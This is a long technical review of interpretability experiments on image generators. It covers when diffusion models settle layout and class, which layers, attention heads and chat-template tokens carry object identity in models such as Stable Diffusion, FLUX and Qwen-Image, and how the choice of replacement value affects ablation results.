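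Patashnik and colleagues relied on example pictures and didn't score the layouts. They also found that the best steps for switching varied slightly with the prompt and the seed, so the boundaries in the table are approximate.

Cross-attention computes both its keys and its values from the prompt, but in the example above, Patashnik and colleagues used the new word only for the values. The keys still came from "balls" until the last step, so that word could keep influencing the layout long after the first six steps.

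They tested the keys and values separately on three pairs of words, making the switch after the first interval. In one test, the prompt changed from "Two puppies on grass" to "Two flowers on grass".

| Computed from the new word | Result |
|---|---|
| Values only | New objects in a layout similar to the old one |
| Keys only | Objects still looked like the old ones |
| Keys and values | New objects, but the old layout was less well preserved |

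Replacing only the values produced a black flower in place of a black puppy. Replacing both the keys and the values produced a picture much like the one generated with "flowers" from the start. In another test, which changed a bird to a kitten, replacing both produced two kittens, one of them where the bird had been.

These examples suggest that the values carry the shape and appearance of the objects, while the keys hardly affect either. But the keys seem to affect layout, since replacing both disturbed it more than replacing the values alone. Some of the control over layout attributed in the table to the first six steps may therefore have come from the old keys in the other 44 steps.

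### When the class becomes fixed

Other experiments use no prompt and test when the class is settled. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs for part of a diffusion model's 1,000 steps, then used the model, which has no class input, to remove it. With a little noise, only details changed. When they added noise for around half the steps, the class changed abruptly.

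To measure this, they passed 10,000 original pictures and the new versions through a classifier. The similarity between the class scores dropped sharply near the halfway point, while the similarity in the classifier's early layers fell gradually and was the highest beyond that point. In one example, a dog became a jaguar but kept its paws and ears. In another, the armrests of a sofa had the shape of a car's headlights.

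Sclocchi and colleagues concluded that low-level features can survive a change of class, and they disputed an earlier claim that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. This seems to conflict with the finding that coarse structure settles first, but part of the difference may come from how they measured similarity. A classifier's early layers respond to edges and colours at particular places, so a large patch of colour that stayed where it was would also raise the similarity measured in those layers. They did not score layout separately.

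*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gives a mathematical account of such transitions. A critical window is a narrow range of times in which a feature of the final picture is decided. Li and Chen model the data as many compact clusters, where "cats" might be one group of clusters and "brown cats" a smaller group within it. Adding noise also shrinks the distances between clusters exponentially over time, so two clusters a distance D apart begin to overlap after a time of roughly ln D.

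Suppose all cat clusters are within 20 units of each other and every other cluster is at least 100 units from any cat. As we add noise, brown cats become indistinguishable from other cats at a time of about ln 20 = 3.0, and cats become indistinguishable from everything else at about ln 100 = 4.6. If we add noise to a brown cat for a time between 3.0 and 4.6 and then remove the noise, we should get a cat of any colour. With more noise, we could get anything. Generation goes from more noise to less, so the image becomes a cat before its colour is settled. Li and Chen prove bounds of this form for a perfectly trained model. *Blink of an eye* (2025) extends the theory to more kinds of data and to other generators, including those that produce text one token at a time.

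Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured the order directly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes of vehicles and animals. Khilar used NVIDIA's EDM model without class labels, and a sampler that added fresh noise at each step. Khilar paused 320 pictures at 12 noise levels and restarted each picture 12 times from each level with different fresh noise, for 46,080 restarts in total. The class counted as settled at a noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts gave the same class as the original run, both at that level and at every lower one.

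The noise level started at 80. The median picture became settled as a vehicle or an animal once the level fell below 2.4, and as a particular class below 1.1. Until then, fresh noise could still change what the picture would show. The seed swap in Stable Diffusion 2.0 gave the opposite result, and the sampler is a likely reason. When a sampler adds noise at every step, the starting noise is only one of many random inputs.

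The order of decisions is more reliable than their exact timing. Khilar also tried a method that needs less compute, which estimates the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes separate into two groups. It ranked the pairs of classes in much the same order as the restarts did, but just rescaling the scores changed the estimated noise levels by a median factor of 4.5.

Timings also depend on the experimental method. Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to finished pictures, while Khilar restarted unfinished ones. Li and Chen expect a feature to change at a lower noise level when noise is added to a finished picture, because the added noise can alter the picture. Only this method works with a deterministic sampler, since restarting an unfinished picture would always give the same result.

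All these measurements come from models without a class input, so the noise has to determine both the class and the layout. Khilar also ran a version of EDM that takes a class label, using equal numbers of each label. The ten classes came out in nearly equal numbers, as we would expect if the label determined the class. What the noise determines therefore depends on what the conditioning has already fixed.

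### A generator with noise, style tokens and a class label

Timing is not an issue with a one-step generator, because it has no later steps at which to add noise or switch the prompt. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that generates images of ImageNet classes from a class label and two separate random inputs.

| Input | Form | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
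| Gaussian noise | A 32×32 grid with four numbers at each point | Image tokens |
| Style tokens | 32 random choices from 64 learned vectors | The conditioning vector |
| Class label | One of 1,000 categories | The conditioning vector |
| Guidance strength | One number, chosen by the user | The conditioning vector |

StyleGAN inspired the style tokens. The model adds the sum of the 32 chosen vectors to the conditioning vector, so the order of the tokens doesn't matter, and swapping one token changes only one of the 32 terms.

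Deng and colleagues trained a small version of the model with and without style tokens. The tokens improved the FID slightly, from 8.86 to 8.46. Because this compares two separately trained models, it doesn't show what the tokens control in a given picture. They might change the colours, the pose or the background, or have little effect on any of these.

A three-way swap would replace the noise, the style tokens and the class label one at a time, with the guidance strength fixed, and measure how much layout and class change each time. The three inputs are drawn independently at random, so squared-distance scores could be read as shares of the variance, as usual. No one appears to have published this experiment. The style tokens are random, like the noise, but enter through the same vector as the class label. If swapping them changed colour and texture but not layout, that would suggest that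 the noise controls layout because it enters as a spatial grid, not simply because it is random.

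## Which layers, heads and text tokens carry layout and identity in text-to-image models?

A prompt can influence a picture through dozens of layers, hundreds of attention heads and all of its tokens. To find which of these matter, researchers give some layers a different prompt, skip a layer, or copy the activations of chosen heads from one generation into another. Many of these studies are about identity, and fewer measure layout. Identity here means which object the picture shows, such as an apple or a banana, and sometimes which particular dog or person.

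### Two prompts in one U-Net

In *P+*, Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose U-Net has 16 cross-attention layers, one at a resolution of 8×8 and five each at 16×16, 32×32 and 64×64. Normally all 16 receive the same prompt, but the researchers gave some of them a different one.

The first experiment used the prompts "red cube" and "green lizard". Three coarse layers (the 8×8 layer and the 16×16 layers on either side of it) received "green lizard", and the other 13 received "red cube". The model drew a red lizard. When the prompts were swapped, it drew a green cube. The three coarse layers were therefore enough to determine the object.

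A larger test used 64 random pairs of prompts, such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". For each pair, one set of layers received the second prompt and the remaining layers received the first. There were eight such sets, starting at the U-Net's coarsest point and growing outwards in both directions, with each new set containing all the layers of the one before. The test generated eight pictures with fixed seeds for every pair and set.

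| Set | Layers added | Layers with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 1 | The 8×8 layer | 1 |
| 2 | The last 16×16 layer before it | 2 |
| 3 | The first 16×16 layer after it | 3 |
| 4 | The remaining 16×16 layer before it | 4 |
| 5 | The second 16×16 layer after it | 5 |
| 6 | The third 16×16 layer after it | 6 |
| 7 | All the 32×32 and 64×64 layers | 16 |

They then used CLIP to compare each picture with the object, colour and style words of both prompts. The object matched the second prompt once the coarse layers received that prompt. The colour didn't match until all 16 layers received it, and style was in between.

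The last step adds ten layers at once, so the test can't show which of them set the colour. It also provides little evidence about layout, although Voynov and colleagues describe the coarse layers as controlling shape and structure. Similarity to the word "house" measures whether the picture shows a house, not where the house is.

The result resembles the one for StyleGAN, where coarse layers controlled pose and face shape and fine layers controlled colour. StyleGAN's coarse layers also come first, so either their resolution or their order could explain what they control. In a U-Net the coarse layers are in the middle, which suggests that resolution matters more.

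Voynov and his co-authors also recorded the attention weights for 2,000 prompts that combined an object with an adjective. The coarse layers gave relatively more weight to the object and the fine layers to the adjective. In this U-Net, then, a word affected the image through the layers that attended to it more, but this does not hold for some newer models.

### Skipping one layer of a diffusion transformer

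All layers of a diffusion transformer usually work on the same grid of image tokens, so an experimenter can't pick out the coarse ones by their resolution. The early layers are commonly thought to encode the overall layout and the later ones to add texture, and *StitchEdit* (2026) presents this as a consistent observation. *Stable Flow* (Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, 2024) tested the layers of FLUX.1-dev without assuming any such order.

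The model has 57 layers, numbered from 0. Each adds its output to its input, so an experimenter can skip a layer by passing the input on unchanged. Avrahami and his co-authors generated reference pictures from 64 prompts, then generated them again with the same seeds and one layer skipped, for every layer in turn. They used DINOv2 to compare the pictures and defined

vitality of a layer = 1 − average similarity to the reference pictures

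In the supplement to the 2025 version of *Stable Flow*, Avrahami and colleagues list ten vital layers: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. They are spread across the network. The list changes little with the similarity measure used. The original DINO gave the same ten layers, while CLIP gave 3 and 4 in place of 25 and 28, and LPIPS gave 4 and 6 in place of those two.

Even when the measures agree, they don't show what each layer does. Skipping layer 0 produced pure noise, skipping layer 18 changed the overall structure and the subject's identity, and skipping layer 56 changed texture and fine detail. All three count as vital because the score only measures change in the picture. Skipping a layer also involves no donor, so it can't show whether the layer could transfer another picture's layout or object.

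Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *FreeFlux*, tested which layers of FLUX depend on position. FLUX encodes the position of each image token by rotating its query and key vectors at every layer. They removed or shifted the positions of the keys in one layer at a time, for 250 pictures, and measured the change with a pixel-based score. Layer 2 depended on position the most and layer 0 the least, and they found no simple relation between a layer's depth and its dependence on position.

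Skipping layer 0 destroys the picture, but altering its positions leaves the picture nearly identical, so the model needs the layer for something other than position. Layer 2 is harder to interpret, because shifting its positions by 20 places produced stripes and other damage instead of moving the object. This shows that the layer needs correct positions, but not that it determines where things go.

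Shin, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*, obtained more direct evidence about layout by copying attention queries and keys from one picture to another. They ran a source prompt and a new prompt side by side in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux models. For roughly the first fifth of the steps, they replaced the new picture's image-token queries and keys with the source's, but left those of the text tokens unchanged. The new pictures stayed close to the source but included the changes in the prompt. When they also replaced the text-token queries and keys, the results became less stable if the two prompts were very different.

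The swap did not change the values, which suggests that the attention pattern among image tokens carries much of the layout. Visualisations of that pattern also showed the scene's spatial structure. This evidence is mostly examples, and Shin and colleagues did not score layout and identity separately.

### Copying a source picture into a band of layers

Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, tested bands of 15 layers in Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a model with 60 blocks that edits a picture according to a written instruction. (A block here is what other studies call a layer.) The model processes 4,096 tokens for the new picture alongside 4,096 tokens for the source. Inside a chosen band, Li and Ye mixed the source's keys and values into those of the new picture:

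new key = α × source key + (1 − α) × original key

and likewise for the values. With α = 0.3, this is a partial swap. They ran 100 edits with each band and scored the results in two ways: how well CLIP matched the picture to the instruction, and how similar it was to the source according to DINOv2. Their composite score is the average of the two.

| Blocks with mixing | Match to instruction | Similarity to source | Composite |
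|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2193 | 0.5565 | 0.3879 |
| 0–14 | 0.2231 | 0.7539 | 0.4885 |
| 15–29 | 0.2190 | 0.5653 | 0.3921 |
| 30–44 | 0.2203 | 0.5852 | 0.4028 |
| 45–59 | 0.2036 | 0.8109 | 0.5073 |

The first and last bands have the highest composite scores, but when Li and Ye looked at the images, they found near-copies of the source that ignored the instruction. The composite rewards copying because a perfect copy has a similarity of 1, so it would score 0.60 even if its match to the instruction were only 0.20. That is higher than any score in the table. The instruction-match score is too insensitive to reveal the problem. Li and Ye describe this score as at or below the baseline in both bands, but their figure for blocks 0–14 is slightly above the baseline.

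They concluded that blocks 30–44 control structure, because only that band improved both scores without copying the source. That makes it the best band for editing, but not necessarily the one that carries the most layout or identity. Mixing the source into the first or last 15 blocks made the output almost a copy of it, so those blocks can transfer far more of the source than blocks 30–44.

In blocks 30–44, raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 mixed in more of the source but unexpectedly lowered the similarity to it from 0.585 to 0.438, below the level with no mixing. This was probably because the mixed keys and values were off-distribution. A low score after a partial swap therefore doesn't show that the band carries little information about the source.

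Li and Ye also divided the 28 denoising steps into four groups of seven and mixed only in blocks 30–44. Mixing in the first seven steps gave a composite score of 0.4022, about 96% of the gain over the baseline from mixing in all 28 (0.4028). Each of the other groups gained less than 0.001. This result fits the earlier evidence that composition settles early, but it comes from one model and one band of blocks, and nearly all the gain is in similarity to the source.

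### Tokens with almost no meaning of their own

The search covers parts of the text as well as layers and steps. Older text-to-image models encode the prompt with CLIP or a similar network. Qwen-Image uses a language model that also takes images as input, and the software first wraps the prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. The image generator receives five template tokens after the prompt, but not the part of the template before it. The five tokens are a marker that ends the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens the next message, the word "assistant" and another line break.

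In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated what these five tokens do, starting with how much attention they receive. With the prompt "An apple", image tokens gave 23% of their attention to the template tokens and only 2% to the prompt itself. Over the 553 prompts of GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects, the template received 76% of image tokens' attention to text. On a benchmark with prompts about ten times as long, its share fell to 29%, but the average template token still received seven times as much attention as the average prompt token.

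Tokens that attract a lot of attention but have little meaning are called attention sinks. To test whether the template tokens matter, Li and colleagues combined the prompt tokens of one prompt with the template tokens of another. The picture kept the first prompt's object, and only details that the first prompt hadn't specified changed. It didn't move towards the second prompt, as it should have if the template tokens already contained information about that prompt.

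They then averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used this average in 40 other prompts. The median similarity to the original pictures, measured with DINOv3, was 0.99, and the mean was 0.93. The mean is lower because a few pictures changed drastically. Some lost an attribute or showed the wrong number of objects, and some turned into a generic portrait of a person.

The portrait is what the model produces from an empty prompt. Li and colleagues think the altered conditioning was too weak in these cases to make the model produce the requested object, so it produced its default image instead. Consistent with this, stronger classifier-free guidance mostly restored the requested object. Removing "a photo of" from the prompts used to compute the average made no difference, so those words weren't the source of the portraits.

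The template tokens therefore contain little about the particular prompt when they enter the image generator. They could still matter later, because their values change from block to block and these two swaps altered only their starting values.

### Moving a banana into an apple, head by head

Li and colleagues next swapped activations between two runs of the generator, one with the prompt "An apple" and one with "A banana". They used a version of Qwen-Image trained to work in two steps, and stopped each run after one denoising step. The model has 60 blocks with 24 attention heads each, 1,440 in total. They copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run, and checked when the apple became a banana.

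Li and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention their image tokens gave to the prompt tokens. The heads that attended most to the word "banana" did not seem to carry the banana's identity, because copying them first made the picture drift towards the default portrait. When they started with the heads that attended least to the prompt, copying about 18% of the heads was enough to produce a banana.

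Both sequences end with the same 1,440 banana heads and differ only in order. Someone who tried only the first order might have concluded that identity is spread across nearly all the heads. Attention to the prompt poorly predicted which heads carried its meaning, unlike in the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the template tokens, which they call implicit semantic registers, or places where the model stores the object's identity while generating the image. The head swap alone can't establish this, because it also copied the queries, keys and values of the image tokens. A head that attends little to the prompt may attend to the template or almost entirely to the image.

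A separate test in their appendix helps distinguish the two. They replaced the queries, keys and values of one group of text tokens at a time, in a growing number of blocks, and left the image tokens alone.

| Tokens replaced with the banana run's | Result |
|---|---|
| Template tokens | The apple changed drastically after a small fraction of the blocks |
| Prompt tokens | The apple stayed until nearly all the blocks had banana values |

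Neither swap produced a banana. Even with all 60 blocks replaced, the picture only moved towards the default. Disturbing the template tokens is therefore enough to remove the apple, but their banana values alone can't create a banana. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens, and especially the image tokens, also carry part of the object's identity, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests.

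### From the prompt to the image to the template

If the template tokens initially contain almost no information about the apple, they must get it inside the generator. To find out how, Li and colleagues prevented the template tokens from attending either to the prompt tokens or to the image tokens in the first k blocks, and increased k step by step.

Blocking attention to the prompt left the apple largely intact. Blocking attention to the image erased it once the block covered the first two layers, though blocking it in the first layer alone had little effect. Li and colleagues infer a route with two stages:

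1. In the first block, image tokens attend to the prompt tokens and pick up the meaning of "apple".
2. In the second block, template tokens attend to the image tokens and pick it up from there.

Image tokens in later blocks can then get it back from the template. The first block alone makes no difference because the image tokens enter it as pure noise and contain nothing yet for the template tokens to pick up.

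This comparison is weakened by the difference in mask size, since one mask covers the two prompt tokens in "An apple" and the other covers thousands of image tokens. Removing all the image tokens forces the template tokens to give all their attention to a handful of text tokens, which never happens in normal use and may do damage of its own. A better control would keep the image tokens but take their values from the banana run. If the template tokens get the identity from the image, this should push them towards the banana.

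Even so, the experiments show that the word "apple" can enter through the prompt tokens while the apple's identity depends largely on the image and template tokens, and on heads other than those that attend most strongly to the prompt tokens. Swapping the prompt tokens after the first few blocks, or the heads that attend to them, would have suggested that the prompt hardly matters, even though the picture shows an apple only because of the prompt.

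### Early, middle and late heads

To see how the effect varies with depth, Li and colleagues took the roughly 270 heads that had turned the apple into a banana and swapped them in three groups.

| Blocks | Heads in the group | Share of all heads in these blocks | Result of swapping only this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89 | 37% | The fruit changed cleanly, in both directions |
| 11–50 | 96 | 10% | Almost no change |
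| 51–60 | 85 | 35% | The fruit changed, with some distortion |

They interpret this to mean that early blocks determine the identity, middle blocks pass it on and late blocks refine it. The result for the early blocks supports the first part, but the rest is less certain. If swapping only the late heads can turn an apple into a banana, those heads can do more than refine. A swap with no effect also doesn't show that the middle heads pass anything on, since they may be unnecessary or other components may compensate for them.

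Template tokens receive almost no attention in the first block and the most around block 20. That peak falls within blocks 11–50, where swapping heads hardly affected the fruit. The apple's identity seems to reach the template tokens earlier, by block 2.

Li and colleagues also identified heads in which image tokens attend almost entirely to one another. Switching off even a small fraction of these heads broke the picture into a mosaic of unrelated patches, so they keep the picture spatially coherent. This is the study's closest evidence about layout, but it doesn't show whether the heads determine where each object goes, because the mosaic has no proper layout.

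### Removing the heads that attend to the prompt

If the heads that attend most to the prompt don't carry identity, the model should still work without them. Li and colleagues tested this on GenEval by switching off 288 heads, a fifth of the total, during the last 80% of the denoising steps. They chose the heads in three different ways, and also scored the images with HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences.

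| Heads switched off | Correct on GenEval | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 9.56 |
| Those attending most to the prompt | 75.5% | 9.29 |
| Those attending most to the template | 69.6% | 8.03 |
| Random | 51.3% | 4.86 |

This is stronger evidence than the fruit swaps, because it covers hundreds of prompts and includes a random control of equal size. The heads that attend to the prompt are the most dispensable of the three groups. Switching off 360 of them, a quarter of all heads, removed 20% of the computation in the attention layers and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points.

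Li and colleagues overstate their result when they call these heads causally inert. They left the heads on during the first 20% of the steps because those steps are more sensitive and settle the object's identity, so the heads may well matter there. Switching off 360 heads also changed the pictures, though the right objects were usually present. The preference score fell from 9.56 to 8.76, and the LPIPS distance from the original pictures was 0.39.

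The random control also qualifies the claim about the template. Removing the heads that attend most to the template caused a 6.5-point drop, while removing random heads caused a drop of nearly 25 points. A random selection probably includes more of the heads that keep the picture coherent, which seem to matter most.

### How far the template result extends

The transplant tests used a two-step version of the model for one denoising step, so they can't show when identity is settled over a normal 50-step run. The main experiments used a single seed. Li and colleagues showed the same pattern for several other pairs of prompts, but judged the results by eye and did not report a success rate over many pairs. Each prompt in the main example names a single fruit with no background or position, so there was little layout to transfer.

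The head swap gave similar results in two other models, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, which also use language models to encode the prompt. In FLUX.2, the 33 template tokens receive 92% of the attention that image tokens give to text, but this attention is spread over the words of a system message instead of falling mainly on one marker.

Tokens outside a chat template can also attract this much attention. In *TSGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion transformer on captions with fixed section headings, and the headings and separators received more than 20 times the attention of an average token. Prompts without the headings drew less attention to the text in the early steps and gave worse pictures. Still, the model does not seem to need these attention sinks, since a version trained to suppress them scored 59.0 on unformatted prompts, up from 55.5.

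*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing the strongest sink in trained Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL models didn't reduce how well the pictures matched their prompts, but changed their appearance about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens. In Qwen-Image, by contrast, disturbing the template tokens inside the generator could remove the object. These results needn't conflict, because Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL have no chat template, and removing a sink differs from giving it another prompt's values. Still, a sink in one model may have a different function from a sink in another.

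### Comparing the layer maps

The studies so far tested different models in different ways, so their findings are hard to compare. In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on three diffusion transformers: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. For 633 prompts about colour, shape or spatial relationships, they altered one block at a time by skipping it, setting its text activations to zero or doubling them. A vision-language model then answered questions about whether each picture matched its prompt.

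Skipping a block did the most harm near the beginning and end of each network. Setting the text to zero usually did more harm than skipping the block, especially in the first 20 or so blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Qwen-Image was more robust, and only its first and last few blocks mattered much.

Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that early blocks establish the meaning and late blocks add detail. Zeroing the text may also do more harm early on because text activations pass from each block to the next. Removing them in block 5 can deprive all the later blocks of the prompt, while removing them in block 35 affects only a few. Zeroing an early block could therefore do more harm even if every block used the prompt in the same way.

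| Model | Intervention | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (U-Net) | Different prompt in some layers | Coarse middle layers for the object, fine outer layers for colour |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Layer skipped | 0, 7, 8 and 9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Layer skipped | 0–2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Key positions altered | Layer 2, with almost no effect in layer 0 |
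| FLUX.1-dev | Text set to zero | Roughly the first 20 |
| Qwen-Image | Text set to zero | First and last few |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Heads copied from another prompt's run | First ten and last ten |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Source picture mixed in | First 15 and last 15 |

In all three results for the Qwen-Image family, the layers at the two ends of the network matter most and the middle layers matter little. The results come from different teams, interventions and measures, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

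It doesn't carry over to FLUX.1-dev, where two of the most important layers, 17 and 18, are about a third of the way through. Layer 18 is the last one with separate weights for text and image tokens, and Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that this boundary may explain why skipping it damages the image so much. If so, layer 18 matters because of how FLUX is designed, and there is no reason to expect an equivalent layer in Qwen-Image, which has separate weights throughout.

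Results for a single model can also differ. In FLUX.1-dev, layer 0 is among the most important when an experimenter skips it and the least important when an experimenter alters its positions. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different interventions, so a claim that a layer "matters" is incomplete if it leaves out the intervention.

The evidence only partly supports the common view that early layers set layout and late layers set texture. Skipping the last layer of FLUX mainly changed texture, and zeroing the text in late blocks only slightly reduced how well the image matched the prompt. But the late heads of Qwen-Image could change an object's identity from apple to banana, and mixing a source picture into the model's last 15 blocks reproduced nearly the whole picture.

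These transformers don't separate colour from arrangement across their blocks the way the U-Net separated object from colour across its layers. In *TexTailor*, the curves for colour, shape and spatial relationships had similar forms across the blocks. This may be due to the method, which sets the text to zero and so removes the colour words and the position words together. Voynov and his co-authors could separate object from colour because they used two prompts that differed in both and gave each layer one prompt or the other.

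An equivalent test of layout in a transformer would use two prompts that differ only in position, such as "an apple on the left" and "an apple on the right", and copy the outputs of attention heads from one run to the other. The heads that change the apple's position may differ from those that change it into another object, such as a banana.

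## What should the replaced part be replaced with?

To learn what the class embedding does when a generator draws a koala, an experimenter could replace that embedding with zeros, the average over all classes, or the embedding for "school bus". These replacements would probably give three different pictures, even though the generator and the replaced part are the same. A swap score therefore measures the effect of one kind of replacement, and each kind helps answer a different question.

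| Replacement | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the part contributes nothing? | The part may never be zero in normal use |
| Random noise | What happens if the part's information is damaged? | Noise rarely resembles a real activation |
| Average | What happens without the information specific to this picture? | The average may be an unusual value |
| Null embedding | What does the generator draw without an instruction? | It exists only for the conditioning |
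| Random donor | How much does the part's ordinary variation change the picture? | The donor differs in many ways at once |
| Matched donor | Does the part carry one particular property? | Someone has to construct the match |
| Value causing the largest change | What is the most the part can do? | That value may be very rare |

Replacing the latent z with random noise is the same as replacing it with the z of a random donor, because z is itself random noise. The two replacements differ for an attention head, because the numbers in its output are correlated and independent noise doesn't reproduce those correlations.

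Replacing a part with its average removes what is specific to one picture, but the average may be a value that never occurs in normal use. For example, if a part is +1 when the koala is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, its average is 0. In Qwen-Image, replacing template tokens with their average turned a few pictures into a generic portrait.

A null embedding is safer if the model was trained with it. For example, *Nested Diffusion Models Using Hierarchical Latent Priors* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced part of the conditioning with a learned "empty" token 10% of the time during training. But with classifier-free guidance, replacing c with the null embedding removes the instruction and also switches off guidance, which can change the look of the whole picture. This happens because the two estimates that the sampler combines are then the same, e, and the formula gives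 (1 + w) × e − w × e = e.

A matched donor differs from the receiver in one respect, such as whether the apple is on the left or the right. A random donor might also differ in the fruit, the lighting and the background.

### Damage that looks like control

Suppose one number inside a generator equals 5 for every picture. Swapping it between two pictures does nothing, so the number can't be the reason one shows a koala and the other a bus. But later layers may depend on it. Setting it to zero could turn every picture into grey static, and both the layout measure and the classifier would record a large change. An experimenter who only tried setting it to zero might wrongly conclude that this number controls layout and class.

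Static is easy to notice, but an off-distribution value can also produce a plausible result. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a tiny classifier. It has three units. Each computes a weighted sum of four input values plus a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The classifier chooses class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues subtracted the average class B input from the average class A input and added the difference to each class B input.

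| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

Both altered inputs end up in class A, but the first gets there through unit 3, which is inactive for every ordinary input. So although the experiment seems to have found what distinguishes the classes, it shows only that the network can reach class A this way, not how it normally recognises that class.

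The same example shows a danger of averages. The average of the two class A inputs gives a total of exactly zero, so the network puts it in class B.

Using real donor values doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two activations always form a point within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle, so this pair never occurs normally even though each number does. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive swapping of this kind always produces such combinations, unless the normal range is a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

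Moving an activation outside its normal range can also be harmless. If the next layer responds only to whether a number is positive, changing that number from 2 to 7 makes no difference. But harm may appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the classifier, the altered input stayed in class A when an additional input was below 0.75, but moved to a third class when it was between 0.75 and 1, which no ordinary input did. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves activations from their normal range. For an image generator, this means trying several receivers and prompts.

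### Faithful interventions

Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if every picture it produces is one that the unaltered generator could have made from some latent. For example, moving a koala to the right is faithful if some latent already produces the resulting picture. Setting one neuron so high that it saturates later neurons is usually unfaithful, because the result may contain artefacts the generator never produces on its own.

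This is why Besserve and colleagues took their replacement values from a second run of the generator, which ensures that the replaced channels have values that can occur together. The full combination of replaced and remaining channels is only guaranteed to be one the generator could produce itself if the two groups also depend on different latents, and in most generators they depend on the same ones. Besserve and colleagues call a group of channels modular if any of its values can occur with any values of the remaining channels. This is the equivalent of the box in the proof by Grant and colleagues.

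An unfaithful hybrid can still be useful. Besserve and colleagues were also interested in combinations that a generator wouldn't normally draw, such as an object against an unfamiliar background. Such a hybrid shows what the generator can combine, but it is weaker evidence of how the generator makes ordinary pictures.

### Choosing the least harmful constant

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can change a model's output. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing adds misleading information. This may make the model treat the input as a different one or contradict the information in other parts of the model. Replacing a koala's class embedding with a bus's does both, since it removes "koala" and inserts "bus".

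To isolate deletion, they replace the part with a single constant for all inputs, and choose the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ loss(output with the part set to a, original output) ]

Optimal ablation replaces the part's output with the constant that does the least damage on average. A constant contains no information about the current input, so the deletion is complete. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over different constants, and that can't be lower than the damage from the best one. Any extra damage from zeros, the mean or a random donor must therefore come from spoofing, where the replacement gives the rest of the model misleading information.

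Li and Janson tested this on the small version of GPT-2, with sentences about two people in which the model has to supply the right name. They replaced one attention head or other component at a time. Their matched donors were the same sentences with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this replacement's damage (median) | Rank correlation with matched donors |
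|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random donor | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, almost 90% of the damage from zeroing was avoidable. Of the replacements tested, zeroing also gave the component ranking that agreed least with the ranking from matched donors.

Noise can also make the important layers stand out less. In a larger GPT-2, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual sentence and then restored five attention layers at a time at the last word. The best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer when they hid the subject with noise, and 42.6% when they hid it with an optimal constant. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Basu and his co-authors used noise in a similar way to locate knowledge in Stable Diffusion, so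 their results for each layer might also change with another replacement.

To use optimal ablation on pictures, the experimenter has to choose how to measure the distance between them, and the constant that best preserves layout may not best preserve class. The method also measures how much the picture depends on the part's information, not what another ordinary value would do. Swapping in a bus's class embedding can show that the embedding turns a koala into a bus, which a constant chosen to keep pictures close to their originals can't show.

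The choice of replacement matters less in simple cases. If the output is a linear function of independent parts and the loss is squared distance, the best constant replacement for a part is its mean. Using the mean causes exactly half the average squared change that a random donor causes, so both methods rank the parts in the same order. For example, if Y = 3z + c and z has variance 1, the average squared change is 9 with the mean and 18 with a random donor.

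### How large is the change?

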